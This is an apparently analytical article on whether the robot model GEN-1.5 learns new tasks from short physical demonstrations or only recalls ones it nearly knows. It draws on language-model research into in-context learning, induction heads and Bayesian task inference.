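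Nine days after GEN-1.5 was announced, the roboticist Chris Paxton (2026) wrote in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics* that in-context learning does not seem to arise naturally in robot models as it does in language models, and that developers often have to train for it specifically. That is a fair description of most earlier systems. But according to Generalist AI, GEN-1.5, which Paxton counts among the year's most exciting results, was not trained specifically for this ability.

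Generative video models are a closer comparison than text models. *Video models are in-context learners*, from Google DeepMind, reports that two existing models, Gemini Omni 1.1 and Seedance 2.5, can learn from examples in their input with no change to their weights or architecture. On many of the tasks tested, the models made fewer errors when given more examples. This makes GEN-1.5's ability seem less peculiar to one company's model. It is weaker evidence that the ability arises without training for it, because testing a finished model doesn't show what its developers trained it to do.

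Generalist AI says the reason the ability emerges from pretraining is "difficult to pinpoint" and offers two hypotheses, both about patterns in the recordings. Li Yuan accurately reports that the company has no definite answer yet, but it would go too far to say that the builders have no idea how the model does it. IoT Tech News slightly overstates how much is understood, because it gives the two hypotheses without the company's admission of uncertainty.

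Interviews have added little. In episode 161 of the podcast *American Optimist*, the investor Joe Lonsdale talked to Pete Florence about GEN-1.5 and its emergent abilities. The episode's notes highlight "self-taught ambidexterity", the robot's unplanned use of either hand or both, and list a segment on scaling laws, but they mention no cause for in-context learning.

The ability arose partly because training a model with memory to predict actions rewards it for using earlier events as examples whenever they make the next action easier to predict. Generalist AI has not established which features of its recordings made such examples useful often enough, or why the model learned to use memory in a way general enough to work even when the input cuts abruptly from someone else's pencil pouch to the one in front of the robot.

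## Does the model learn a new task or recall one it nearly knows?

When GEN-1.5 opens a jar after receiving a recording of someone opening one, it may have learned how from the recording. Or it may have learned how in pretraining, and the recording only prompted it to use that skill. Generalist AI leans towards the second explanation, describing adaptation from a few seconds of data as "closer to reminding the model of something it nearly knows" than to training in the usual sense.

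A formula makes the idea of recall precise. Suppose pretraining gave the model a stock of skills, numbered k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, each with its own policy πₖ. If the model only recalls, then

π(a | o, d) = Σₖ p(k | o, d) πₖ(a | o).

If the model is recalling a task, the demonstration changes how likely it is to use each stored skill but does not change the skills. Picking one of 1,000 equally likely skills takes only about ten bits of information, which a three-second recording can easily supply. If the model is learning a new task, its actions also depend on something in the recording that no stored skill contains, such as which way an unfamiliar latch slides.

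Li Yuan argues that a demonstration of 3 to 12 seconds cannot teach a robot from scratch how to grasp and control objects, and can only show it what to do now. That is surely right about motor skill, but the task could still be new even if every movement in it is familiar. Huang and colleagues therefore distinguish three things a demonstration might do for a robot that puts objects away. It might select a routine the robot already knows, such as using the left bin. It might combine a familiar rule about color with a familiar rule about order. Or it might reveal a rule that training never included, such as which size of object goes in which slot. The second case falls between recall and learning, because the robot does something new without learning a new rule.

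### Task recognition and task learning in language models

Researchers have faced the same question with language models. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) gave models 16 worked examples, such as film reviews labelled positive or negative, and then replaced the correct labels with random ones. If the models had been learning from the examples how to label a review, this should have ruined their performance. Across 12 models, including GPT-3, scores mostly fell by no more than five percentage points. Replacing the example inputs with unrelated text lowered scores more, by 3 to 16 points in most of the cases tested. The models seem to have used the examples to tell what kind of text and answers to expect, and then relied on what they already knew about reviews.

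The drop was smallest, under one point, in MetaICL, which its developers had trained specifically to learn from examples. So paired training does not guarantee that a model learns the content of its examples either.

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) separated the two processes in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*. They defined task recognition as identifying a familiar task from the examples and applying what the model already knows, and task learning as picking up a new mapping from inputs to labels. When the labels are random, the model can use only recognition. To isolate learning, they removed the instructions and replaced labels such as "positive" and "negative" with arbitrarily assigned numbers, so that only the examples showed which number meant what.

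Recognition appeared even in the smallest models. With eight randomly labelled examples, a GPT-3 version with 350 million weights beat guessing by about ten points, and neither larger models nor more examples helped much. Learning depended heavily on model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model did as well when the labels were arbitrary numbers as when they were the ordinary, correct ones, while small models gained little from extra examples.

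By analogy, one demonstration should mostly help GEN-1.5 recognize a task it nearly knows. The analogy is loose because a review's label is a single word, while a physical prompt records a whole movement and what the cameras saw. One recording can therefore show how an unfamiliar latch works, even though one labelled review isn't enough to show what "0" means.

A harsher test reverses the labels, so that positive reviews in the examples are labeled "negative" and negative ones "positive". A model that follows the examples will then give answers that are wrong by ordinary standards, and its accuracy should fall far below 50%. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it mostly followed the examples. Small models largely kept to the usual meanings. The original GPT-3 models fell only to the level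 of guessing, even the largest, which Pan and colleagues found could learn arbitrary labels. A model that can learn a new rule can apparently still fail when the rule contradicts an old one.

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, found the same weakness in newer open models with 1 to 12 billion weights. Llama 3.1 8B classified 92.5% of a set of film reviews correctly after eight examples with correct labels and 47.4% after eight with reversed labels. The reversed examples lowered the model's accuracy without teaching it the reversed rule.

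Training data, as well as model size, can affect how much a model relies on the examples in its prompt over what it learned earlier. Google's PaLM could partly follow reversed labels, but versions trained further to follow instructions could not. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that training such models on arbitrary labels restored the ability on some datasets, although that training included no reversed labels.

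Recognition and learning can also happen at the same time. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Cho and Inoue, 2025) traced them to different attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information from earlier input to the current position. Some heads steered the model towards the set of possible labels, and others towards the correct label within that set. *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that models with more competition between them were worse at learning from examples.

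Pan and colleagues concede that even success with arbitrary labels might be an advanced kind of recognition, because a model could be matching the new labels to a distinction it learned in pretraining. Almost any success by GEN-1.5 would be open to the same doubt. It may be more useful to ask how much a demonstrated task can differ from the pretraining data before the robot fails to imitate it.

### What ten gradient steps changed

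Generalist AI's evidence for recall comes mainly from fine-tuning. Ten gradient steps brought the average success rate to 83% (standard deviation 9 percentage points) and changed the weights by less than 0.15%. A single step brought success on one held-out task to 66.5%. The company infers that fine-tuning "slightly reconfigures knowledge already present rather than building new representations".

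The success rates are strong evidence that the model already had nearly everything the robot needed, because no known method could teach an untrained network to control two arms from camera images in ten gradient steps. But the success rates don't show whether the model already had a skill for the whole task or only the movements that make it up.

The weight change is much weaker evidence, as a rough calculation shows. Many developers turn gradients into weight changes with a method called Adam, which moves each weight by roughly the learning rate at every step, almost regardless of how large the model's errors are. If a typical weight has a size of 0.02 and the learning rate is 0.000003, ten steps can move it by at most about

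10 × 0.000003 = 0.00003,

which is 0.15% of 0.02. This limit would be the same if the recordings showed a wholly unfamiliar task, or even random noise. A learning rate of 0.0001 would raise the limit to 5%, and a change of under 0.15% would then need some other explanation. With plain gradient descent, the steps shrink as the gradients do, so a small change might mean that the model had little left to learn. Generalist AI says its settings were similar to those it used in pretraining, but it hasn't published the learning rate, so outsiders can't tell how much the 0.15% means.

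A tiny change in the weights can also change a model's behavior a great deal. A unit in the network might multiply 4,096 inputs by 4,096 weights and add up the results. The terms have mixed signs and mostly cancel, so the total is typically only about √4,096 = 64 times the size of one term. If training shifts every weight by 0.15% in whichever direction raises the total, the shifts add up to 4,096 × 0.0015, or about six times the size of one term. This changes the unit's output by nearly 10%, and a large network has many layers of such units.

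Comparing the model with earlier versions would help. If Generalist AI trained a copy saved in the first week of pretraining for the same ten steps, the weights might change just as little while the robot failed at nearly everything. That would confirm that pretraining supplied the skill, and also that the size of the weight change can't show where the skill came from.

The company also plotted how fine-tuning moved the weights for different tasks, using multidimensional scaling, which draws a flat map that keeps the distances between points as accurate as possible. Each task moved the weights in a different direction. This is evidence against the explanation that the ten steps mainly adapted the model to the test robot and its table, which would presumably have moved the weights in much the same direction every time.

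In a space with as many dimensions as a large model has weights, two directions picked at random are almost exactly perpendicular, so fine-tuning on any two sets of recordings might change the weights in nearly perpendicular directions. Finding such directions for different tasks is therefore not good evidence that the model holds a separate, ready-made skill for each one. Generalist AI could fine-tune the model twice on the same task, using different recordings each time. If the two directions were closer to each other than to those for other tasks, they would reflect the task and not just the particular recordings.

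### A banana, a dustpan and a sheet of paper

GEN-1.5's improvised behavior looks more inventive than recall, but all the detailed examples came from lightly fine-tuned models. Huang and colleagues therefore treat the dustpan example as adaptation through changes to the weights.

For that example, Generalist AI fine-tuned the model on five minutes of people brushing a block into a bowl. When the testers replaced the brush with a banana, the robot swept the block in with the banana. When they gave it a dustpan, the robot stopped sweeping and, as Li Yuan describes it, pushed the block onto the dustpan with its other hand, lifted the dustpan and tipped the block into the bowl.

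In another test, a sheet of paper covered the bowl. The model had taken one gradient step on data in which the bowl was uncovered, but the robot could still remove the paper before putting the block in, and it sometimes put the paper back afterwards. The robot also used its free hand to pull off a Lego brick that had stuck to its fingertips. Models trained to unscrew a jar lid with one hand sometimes used both. The company doesn't report how often any of this happened.

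Generalist AI says that improvisation gets stronger with fewer fine-tuning steps. It attributes this to a lightly adapted model staying closer to its pretraining, which lets it draw on a wider range of behavior. This fits recall, because the brushing data contained no dustpan, so the scooping must have come from elsewhere. But the robot may not have recalled the whole behavior. It could have taken the familiar sequence of pushing dirt onto a dustpan and tipping it into a bin, and applied it to a block and a bowl. Sweeping with the banana required less, since the same motion works with any long object.

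After fine-tuning on placing a single block in a single bowl, models sometimes went further and sorted blocks by color or category. Generalist AI presents this as physical common sense, and it may well be. But pretraining also added a goal that the demonstrations did not contain, which would be a nuisance to a user who wanted only one block moved.

### A search through 1.9 million scenes

To check whether the robot had copied the dustpan trick from its training data, Generalist AI used its text search of 1,891,392 scenes to find the recorded activities closest to the task (a nearest-neighbor search). The company says that the closest ones bore little resemblance to the task and that, to the best of its knowledge, the pretraining data contains no dustpan used this way.

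The company doesn't explain the search further, but a search by language can only find what the descriptions mention. Sliding chopped onion into a bowl with the flat of a knife is similar to brushing a block into a bowl, because both use a long tool to move small objects. But if the description of the onion example is "preparing dinner", a search for the brushing task will probably miss it. For a robot, the similarity that matters is largely in the movement and the contact between objects, which people rarely write down.

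The company also doesn't say how long the scenes are, which matters. If they covered 500,000 hours, the company's lower limit for GEN-1's data, they would average about 16 minutes each, and a description of 16 minutes of housework would leave out most of the individual movements. If each scene lasted only 30 seconds, the descriptions could be much more detailed, but the search would have covered fewer than 16,000 hours, or about 3% of the data.

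The search still makes a near-identical precedent less likely. A search by recorded hand movements, or by the model's internal representation of each scene, would be more likely to find the onion. The company reports the search only for the brushing task, so the search provides no evidence about whether zips and jar lids were new to the model.

### Were the tasks already in the training data?

Skild AI, a competitor, objects that other recent in-context learning systems, including GEN-1.5, mostly cover tasks that are short or already in their training data. It recommends judging such systems separately on how unfamiliar the task is and how long it takes, and it promotes its own model, S1, as doing well on both.

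Skild AI is plainly right about length. Its point about training data is partly a guess, because the data are unpublished, but the guess is reasonable. Skild AI supports it with a remark by Jim Fan of Nvidia, who said that with enough data, "many behaviors can actually be zero-shot", meaning that the robot needs no example. In Fan's view, a model can pick up an unfamiliar object without fine-tuning because it "just knows" what to do in a scene like those it trained on. Success on such a task after a demonstration would be poor evidence that the robot had learned anything from the demonstration.

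When it announced GEN-1.5, Generalist AI said the tasks were "not engineered into the pretraining data beforehand" and that it prompts the model without regard to what that data contains. This addresses the suspicion that staff recorded hundreds of pencil pouches to make the test easy, but the data may still include some. If people open a jar just once in every hundred hours of recording, 500,000 hours would include 5,000 jar openings. Zips, books and stacked cups are also common, though removing a vacuum pad may be rarer.

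The company flatly denies any earlier training only for the task it prompted from a simulator, and it does not say how it established this.

Most of the ten tasks behind the 59% average were probably in the pretraining data in some form, so recall is the more natural explanation for the model's success on them. That would matter little to someone who wants a jar opened, but much more to a factory that has its own way of fitting an unusual part, because the pretraining data might contain nothing similar.

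### Prompts that go against habit

Showing the robot one familiar task and then another in the same scene would reveal whether it uses the demonstration, but a model that only selects among stored skills would also pass. A harder test would be a demonstration that contradicts an object's usual use, much like giving a language model examples with reversed labels. The demonstrator could hold the brush by its bristles and push the cube with the handle, or turn a closed jar upside down and leave the lid on.

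The testers would then count how often the robot copied the recording, reverted to the usual action, or did something muddled. Reverting to the usual action would suggest that habits from pretraining outweigh the demonstration. If the robot reliably followed the recording, recognizing the objects could not by itself explain its success. But turning a jar upside down is a familiar action, so the model might still have selected it from the many skills it already had.

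Failure would also be ambiguous, because GEN-1.5 might be able to learn a new procedure but not suppress an old habit, just as GPT-3 could learn arbitrary labels but not reversed ones. A fairer test of learning would use objects with no usual use, the physical counterpart of arbitrary labels. For example, several boxes could look identical but have different hidden latches. One opens if the robot presses the front and then slides the lid left, another if it lifts a corner and then slides the lid right. Each movement is easy, and only the demonstration shows which ones to make and in what order. Runs with no demonstration, or with a demonstration for a different box, would rule out lucky guesses.

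The size-and-slot rule that Huang and colleagues propose goes further, because the robot would have to work out the rule from demonstrations and apply it to an object that none of them included. One example cannot establish such a rule, but six three-second examples would take up 18 seconds of GEN-1.5's window and leave 12 for the attempt, so a small version of the test is already feasible.

Existing results suggest that it would be difficult. Huang and colleagues cite Show-Harness, a robot system whose testers gave its commands arbitrary names without explaining them. The system succeeded in only one of 20 attempts and worked out 23.3% of the meanings. However, it had to discover the meanings for itself, whereas GEN-1.5 would receive demonstrations. Generalist AI could also run the latch test on copies of the model saved throughout pretraining. If the model succeeded with jars and zips early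 but with strange latches only much later, physical prompting would be following the pattern that Pan and colleagues found in language models of increasing size.

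## Why do models trained to predict sequences learn from examples in their input?

Since GPT-3, researchers have tried to explain why a model trained only to predict text can learn from examples in its input. They mostly study small networks trained on artificial data, so that they can control all of the network's input. Some explanations focus on the statistics of the training data, some on the mechanisms that form inside the network, and some on what an ideal predictor would do with the same input. These explanations are largely compatible because they describe the same process at different levels.

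### Clustered items and rare items

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), Chan, Santoro and colleagues varied the training data of a transformer, the type of network behind GPT-3 and most other language models. Each training sequence contained eight images of handwritten characters, each followed by a numerical label, and then a ninth image whose label the network had to predict. The images came from Omniglot, which contains 20 drawings of each of 1,623 characters from many alphabets. In the basic set-up, every character kept the same label throughout training.

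The network could therefore get the right answer by memorizing which label belongs to which character, which Chan and colleagues call in-weights learning. But if the ninth character had already appeared among the first eight, the network could also copy its label from there. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character appeared three times among the first eight. A different character also appeared three times, so that picking the most frequent label would not work. In the remaining sequences, the characters were chosen at random.

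Two tests then distinguished the methods. One used characters absent from training and assigned them the labels 0 and 1 at random in each sequence, so the correct label could be inferred only from the examples in the input. The other used familiar characters with their usual labels, but the ninth character did not appear among the first eight, so only memorized labels could help.

As the share of bursty sequences in training rose, the network did better on the first test and worse on the second. With 90% bursty sequences, in-context learning also improved as the number of characters rose from 100 to 1,600, and again when rotated and mirrored images raised it to 12,800. The network needed both conditions to learn in context. Burstiness makes it useful to look back at the input, and a large number of characters slows memorization because each one appears rarely.

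Other changes that hindered memorizing also strengthened in-context learning. One was letting a character's label differ between sequences but stay the same within each one, much as "bank" usually keeps one meaning throughout an article. Another was training the network on 20 different drawings of each character instead of one. This second result surprised Chan and colleagues because the variation also makes it harder to match characters within the input, but it hindered memorizing more.

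In these experiments no network was good at both methods at once, although large language models clearly are. The characters had all been equally common, however, whereas in natural language a few words are very common and most are rare. In such a Zipfian distribution, the share of the item with rank x is proportional to 1/x^α, where the exponent α sets how uneven the shares are. With only four items, the shares would be:

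| Exponent α | Most common | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 48% | 24% | 16% | 12% |
| 2 | 70% | 18% | 8% | 4% |

With 12,800 characters and an exponent of 1, the most common character makes up about 10% of the data, the top ten make up about 29%, and the rarest appears roughly once in 128,000 images. A network trained on this distribution memorized the labels of the ten most common characters and could still use its input to label characters it had never seen. In-context learning was weaker when the distribution was more uneven. Natural languages also have an exponent of about 1, although Chan and colleagues caution that the best value may depend on how a model is trained.

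These experiments made it easy to learn from the input. In 90% of the sequences, the correct label appeared in the input three times. The test characters were new, but the network had already been trained to find a matching character and copy its label. The experiments explain why a network comes to rely on its input for unfamiliar items, but they are weak evidence that it can learn an unfamiliar kind of task from its input.

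The type of network mattered too. Chan and colleagues trained recurrent networks on the same data, and they never did better than chance on the in-context test. Recurrent networks compress all earlier input into a fixed-size memory, whereas transformers use attention, which gives them access to any earlier position. *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning* reports the same effects of burstiness, large numbers of items and uneven frequencies in a minimal network built only from attention.

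### Induction heads

Attention makes possible a simple circuit called an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current item and copies whatever came after it. It uses attention heads in two successive layers of the network. Suppose the input is *kiwi 7 plum 4 kiwi*, so that the next item should be 7:

1. In the first layer, a head at each position attends to the position just before it. The 7 now carries the information that *kiwi* preceded it, and the 4 carries the information that *plum* did.
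2. In the second layer, a head at the final *kiwi* compares this word with the information at each earlier position and finds a match at the 7.
3. That head copies the 7 to the final position, and the network predicts 7.

The procedure normally needs more than one layer, because nothing connects the 7 to the second *kiwi* until the first layer has linked the 7 to the word before it. The procedure is the same for any pair of items, so it works even for pairs that never occurred in training.

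*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that attributed most in-context learning in transformers to induction heads, which form at the same time as training error drops sharply. This attribution is disputed. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) mentions a study that found a different set of heads at work when the input contains worked examples of a task.

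Two papers from November 2025 examine when induction heads form, and they appear at first to disagree about the effect of context length. Muşat and colleagues analyzed a very simple transformer that is given N pairs of items and labels and must output the label of one item. They proved, under simplifying assumptions, that the training time until an induction head forms grows with N², so going from 10 pairs to 20 would make it take about four times as long. Before training, the heads spread their attention over the whole input, so the correct label makes up only about 1/N of what the second layer retrieves. The information linking that label to its item is also diluted by a factor of about N, so the signal that training must strengthen is very faint at first.

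Aoyama and colleagues trained small language models on ordinary web text and found that induction heads formed after fewer gradient steps when the context was longer. They fitted a formula to their results,

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62),

where U is the number of gradient steps before induction heads form, B is the number of text passages in each batch and C is the length of each passage in tokens (words or pieces of words). Doubling C cuts the number of steps by about 35%. But each step then covers twice as much text, so the model reads about 30% more text in total before the heads form. The number of weights made no significant difference, from 50 million to 7 billion. With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, the heads never formed.

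The results disagree because the longer contexts contain different things. In Muşat and colleagues' set-up, only one pair is ever relevant, so a longer context adds only distractors. Aoyama and colleagues point out that a longer passage of natural text also contains more repeated word pairs and gives the model more to learn from at each step. In their experiments, these benefits outweighed the added difficulty of searching a longer context.

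They then generated artificial text in which they could control two properties of the repetition. Frequency is how often a token reappears. Reliability is how often a reappearing token is followed by the same token as the first time. Reliability is high if "Francisco" follows "San" each time it appears in a passage, and low if the passage goes on to mention San Diego and San Jose.

Reliability had more than twice the influence of frequency on whether induction heads formed. They formed when tokens recurred at 10% of positions (frequency) and the earlier continuation followed 30% of the time (reliability). They did not form at 30% frequency and 10% reliability, although complete repeats occurred at 3% of positions in both cases. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a boundary to 60 such models, on which the required reliability is about 37% at 10% frequency and about 89% at 1% frequency. The fit is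 approximate, so a model with 10% frequency and 30% reliability could still form induction heads. Zipfian frequencies helped only near this boundary.

This explains how burstiness could lead models to learn from examples in their input. When items come in clusters, a recurring item is more likely to have an earlier copy in the context, and copying what followed it improves prediction if the same thing tends to follow each time. Muşat and colleagues suggest that burstiness might also speed up the formation of induction heads by bringing matching items closer together, as a shorter context would, but they have not tested this.

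### Examples as evidence about the task

A different account starts from what a perfect predictor would do. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021), Xie, Liang and colleagues point out that documents are coherent over long stretches. A page that begins as a recipe usually continues as one, so a model can predict its later sentences better by working out early what kind of document it is. The examples in a prompt illustrate the same task, and the model can identify that task by the same kind of inference. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits Xie and colleagues with being the first to explain in-context learning this way.

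For a robot, the account can be written as

p(action | prompt, scene) = Σ p(action | scene, task) · p(task | prompt),

where the sum runs over all the tasks the model considers possible. This is the earlier formula for recalling stored skills, with tasks in place of skills.

Suppose a task has a probability of 0.2 before the model receives a demonstration. The demonstration has four segments, each three times as likely under this task as under the alternatives. By Bayes' rule, each segment multiplies the odds by three, so the odds rise from 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 to 0.25 × 3⁴ = 20.25. That is a probability of 20.25 / 21.25, or about 0.95.

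| Segments seen | Odds | Probability of the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 6.75 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 20.25 | 0.95 |

If this task calls for a certain movement 90% of the time and the other tasks call for it 10% of the time, the model's probability for that movement rises from 26% to 86%, even though no single segment was conclusive.

The calculation assumes that each segment adds independent evidence. If the last three segments only show more of the motion in the first, the probability should stay close to 0.43. The result also depends heavily on the prior. A task with a prior of 0.001 would reach only about 0.075 after the same four segments, so the model would still most likely do something else.

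Xie and colleagues proved that this kind of inference can work even when prompts look different from the training documents, as a string of unrelated examples does. Their proof covers text from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple models that generate text by moving randomly between unseen states. They also trained transformers and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on a small artificial dataset of this kind, and both learned in context. Chan and colleagues found that LSTMs did not, so whether a recurrent network can learn this way seems to depend on the data.

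So far the sum covers only known tasks, and a task with a prior probability of zero keeps that probability whatever the demonstration shows. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, therefore distinguish two ideal predictors. The memorizing predictor assumes that the current task is one of its training tasks, while the generalizing predictor assumes only that the task comes from the same broad family, which includes tasks absent from training.

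One of their test cases involves drawing balls from urns. Suppose a model was trained on just two urns, one with 20% red balls and the other with 80%, and 60 of the first 100 balls drawn from a new urn are red. The memorizing predictor treats the new urn as the 80% urn and gives the next ball an 80% chance of being red. A generalizing predictor that initially treats every proportion as equally likely gives it a chance of 61/102, or about 60%. After only ten draws, six of them red, the memorizing predictor would have given 76%, so the additional draws make its estimate worse.

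Wurgaft and colleagues trained transformers on the urn task and two other kinds of task. The networks behaved like one of these two predictors or a blend of them, depending on how many tasks they trained on and for how long. A formula with three fitted constants predicted the networks' outputs almost perfectly without using their weights.

The two strategies can also use separate circuits. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences from a fixed set of random sources. Each source had its own table giving the probability that each of ten symbols would come next, given the current one. One circuit identified the source from a summary of the sequence so far and retrieved its table from the weights. The other, an induction head, estimated the table from the input by averaging over what followed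 every earlier occurrence of the current symbol. Only the induction head worked for sources that were not in the training data. An induction head can therefore carry out a form of Bayesian inference, so the two accounts can both be correct.

However, real language models follow Bayes' rule only roughly. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that they violate the martingale property, which a Bayesian learner must satisfy when the order of the data carries no information. If such a learner gives the next ball a 60% chance of being red, its forecast for the ball after that, averaged over the possible colors of the next one, must also be 60%. A language model's average can drift from that figure. The Bayesian formula is therefore better read as what prediction training pushes a model towards than as a procedure the model follows exactly.

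### In-context learning in a model trained on DNA

Nearly all the early evidence came from models trained on human language, and some researchers attributed in-context learning to features of language such as parallel phrases or the way sentences combine smaller parts. In *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025) tested this by comparing Evo2, a family of models trained to predict the next letter in DNA sequences, with Qwen3, a family of language models. The largest Evo2 model has 40 billion weights and took roughly as much computing to train as the largest Qwen3 model in the comparison, which has 14 billion.

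The tasks had to be expressible in DNA's four letters, so Breslow and colleagues used strings of eight bits. A hidden rule turned each string into another, for instance by reversing it or flipping every bit. For Evo2, two randomly chosen DNA letters stood for 0 and 1, and for Qwen3 two random digits did. The models received between 1 and 128 examples of a rule and then had to apply it to a new string. The researchers tested 100 rules, with eight trials of each at every number of examples.

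With 128 examples, the two larger Evo2 models were right more than 40% of the time, and the largest Qwen3 model approached 35%. In both families, each doubling of the number of examples raised accuracy by roughly the same amount. Always choosing the most common output among the examples did much worse than the models when there were many examples, and did not improve with more of them. The test string was always new, so a model could not find it in the input and copy its answer.

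This result is evidence against the idea that in-context learning requires human language. The statistics of the data may still matter. DNA is full of repeats and recurring motifs, and Breslow and colleagues acknowledge that it may share the relevant statistical properties with language. Chan and colleagues had expected their findings to apply to many kinds of natural data. In-context learning also doesn't require a pure transformer, since Evo2 mixes attention with convolutional layers, which combine nearby positions in a fixed pattern.

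The test format favors Evo2 because long strings of a few symbols resemble its training data much more than Qwen3's, so the results don't show that DNA models are better at in-context learning. When the rule was to repeat the input, Evo2 succeeded in 62.5% of trials and Qwen3 in 12.5%, yet Qwen3 does this easily when the examples have a more familiar layout. With just one example, Evo2 did far worse than choosing the most common output would have, and its largest model needed 16 examples before it was reliably better. The study extends in-context learning to a new kind of data, but gives little support to the idea that one example should be enough.

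### When further training removes the ability

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that in-context learning can disappear with more training, even if it lowers prediction error. They repeated the experiment with handwritten characters, using only bursty sequences, and ran most of their training for up to 50 million steps, whereas the 2022 experiments had stopped at 500,000. In-context learning rose to a peak and then declined as the network gradually came to rely on memorized labels. Training error kept falling throughout, so a developer could not have detected the decline from training error alone.

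Deeper networks did not avoid the decline in in-context learning. Networks with wider layers, which have more room to hold information at each position, lost the ability more slowly. Training on more characters also slowed the loss, and a Zipfian distribution with an exponent of 1 delayed both the rise and the fall of in-context learning. With an exponent of 2, it never appeared. L2 regularization, a penalty on large weights, was the most effective remedy. A moderate penalty seemed to stop the decline for as long as the experiments ran, though the network then memorized few labels or none.

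Singh and colleagues did not test large language models, and they knew of no documented case of one losing the ability to learn from examples in its input. They suggest that the huge vocabulary and uneven word frequencies of natural language may delay the loss until after an ordinary training run would have ended.

The Bayesian account helps explain why the ability fades. On the finite set of tasks used in training, the memorizing predictor is more accurate because it only has to recognize the task, not work it out from noisy examples. But it is also more complex, because it has to store every task. Wurgaft and colleagues propose that training favors simple solutions early on and gives more weight to accuracy as the network sees more data, so a network can start by generalizing and later switch to memorizing. Adding tasks makes the memorizing solution more complex, which delays the switch.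 In their experiments, the delay grew faster than the number of tasks.

Gibson and colleagues found two thresholds in the number of sources a network trains on. Below the lower one, the memorizing circuit formed before the induction head could. Between the two, the induction head formed first, but the memorizing circuit later displaced it. Halving the distance to the upper threshold made the generalizing phase last about four times as long. Above the upper threshold, the network seemed to generalize indefinitely, apparently because it could no longer store and retrieve so many tables reliably. If this carries over to larger models, the ability to learn from examples should last as long as the training data contains more tasks than the model can memorize.

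*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) examines a two-layer network as its in-context learning faded. A hybrid strategy replaced it, in which the network used its weights to work out the right label but could produce that label only if it appeared in the input. Both strategies used nearly the same second layer. The change was in the first layer, where the attention heads switched from attending to the previous position to attending to their own, which broke the link between each label and the image before it.

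The shared second layer may also explain why in-context learning appeared at all, even though the network later abandoned it. Training on the slower strategy developed a layer that in-context learning could use. When the training data allowed only in-context learning, the network learned very slowly, but it learned quickly when given the second layer of a network that had finished training on the ordinary data. The 2025 paper also reports that in-context learning persisted when the earlier example was the same image as the query, instead of another drawing of the same character, because matching was easier.

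Turnbull and Simon (2026) argue in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* that the rise and fall of in-context learning does not require competing circuits. They studied kernel regression, which cannot form circuits because it only learns how to weight a fixed set of features. Each task was a hidden linear rule, and the input gave a few noisy examples of it. As the training data grew, the method first predicted according to the average of the training tasks. Its error on new tasks then fell as it came close to the right answer for any task, and rose again as its predictions drifted towards whichever training task was nearest.

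The generalizing solution is roughly a simplified version of the memorizing one. Training fits the simple parts of a function before the complicated ones, and the simple parts are enough to work out a new task from examples. The complicated parts encode the peculiarities of the tasks in the training set. Turnbull and Simon therefore describe a model that generalizes as underfitting, meaning it has not yet fitted its training data as closely as it could.

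Turnbull and Simon also tested transformers, which can form circuits. They kept the number of training tasks the same but adjusted the tasks so that the set looked more like a random sample from a bell-shaped distribution, with fewer peculiarities to learn. The transformers then took much longer to start memorizing. Turnbull and Simon conclude that the number of tasks matters less than how evenly the tasks represent the family they come from. So far they have shown this only for linear rules, where researchers can write down the whole family in one line.

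## Do those explanations fit recordings of physical work?

Generalist AI offers two hypotheses, both drawn from research on language models, for why GEN-1.5 can follow a demonstration. The first is that recordings of physical activity may be bursty and Zipfian, as text is. The second is that physical work naturally repeats itself, and that the model may have learned to detect and extend these patterns. The company has published no evidence for either.

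The burstiness hypothesis is almost certainly based on the handwritten-character experiments by Chan and colleagues. The repeated-cycle hypothesis probably draws on *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines* (Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues, 2023). Pete Florence and Andy Zeng, who co-wrote that paper, later co-founded Generalist.

### Language models that continue a movement

Mirchandani and colleagues showed that language models can continue patterns that have nothing to do with language. They wrote the height of a sine wave at successive points as whole numbers from 0 to 100 and had the models predict the next numbers. Several models continued the wave almost perfectly, and errors shrank with longer inputs and larger models.

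The researchers then tested a language model on a robot's movements. A person guided the arm through a sweeping motion over part of a table for 20 to 30 seconds, while a program recorded the gripper's position and orientation about three times a second. Each reading consisted of seven whole numbers, so a 30-second sweep produced about 630 numbers. The model received the first 420 and predicted the other 210. In another test, it received two loops drawn on a whiteboard and continued with a third.

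*Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) suggests that the ability to learn from worked examples in a prompt comes from published text. Such text often contains a series of sequences that follow one pattern, as these prompts do. Li Yuan gives a similar example from physical work, where someone who has tightened one screw usually goes on to tighten the next.

The movement experiments still differ considerably from GEN-1.5. The models had trained on text and received no camera images, and the robot carried out the predicted movements without correcting them. The models also continued each pattern from where the input stopped, whereas a robot given a physical prompt has to start the task over with the objects in different places.

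### Five mugs in thirty seconds

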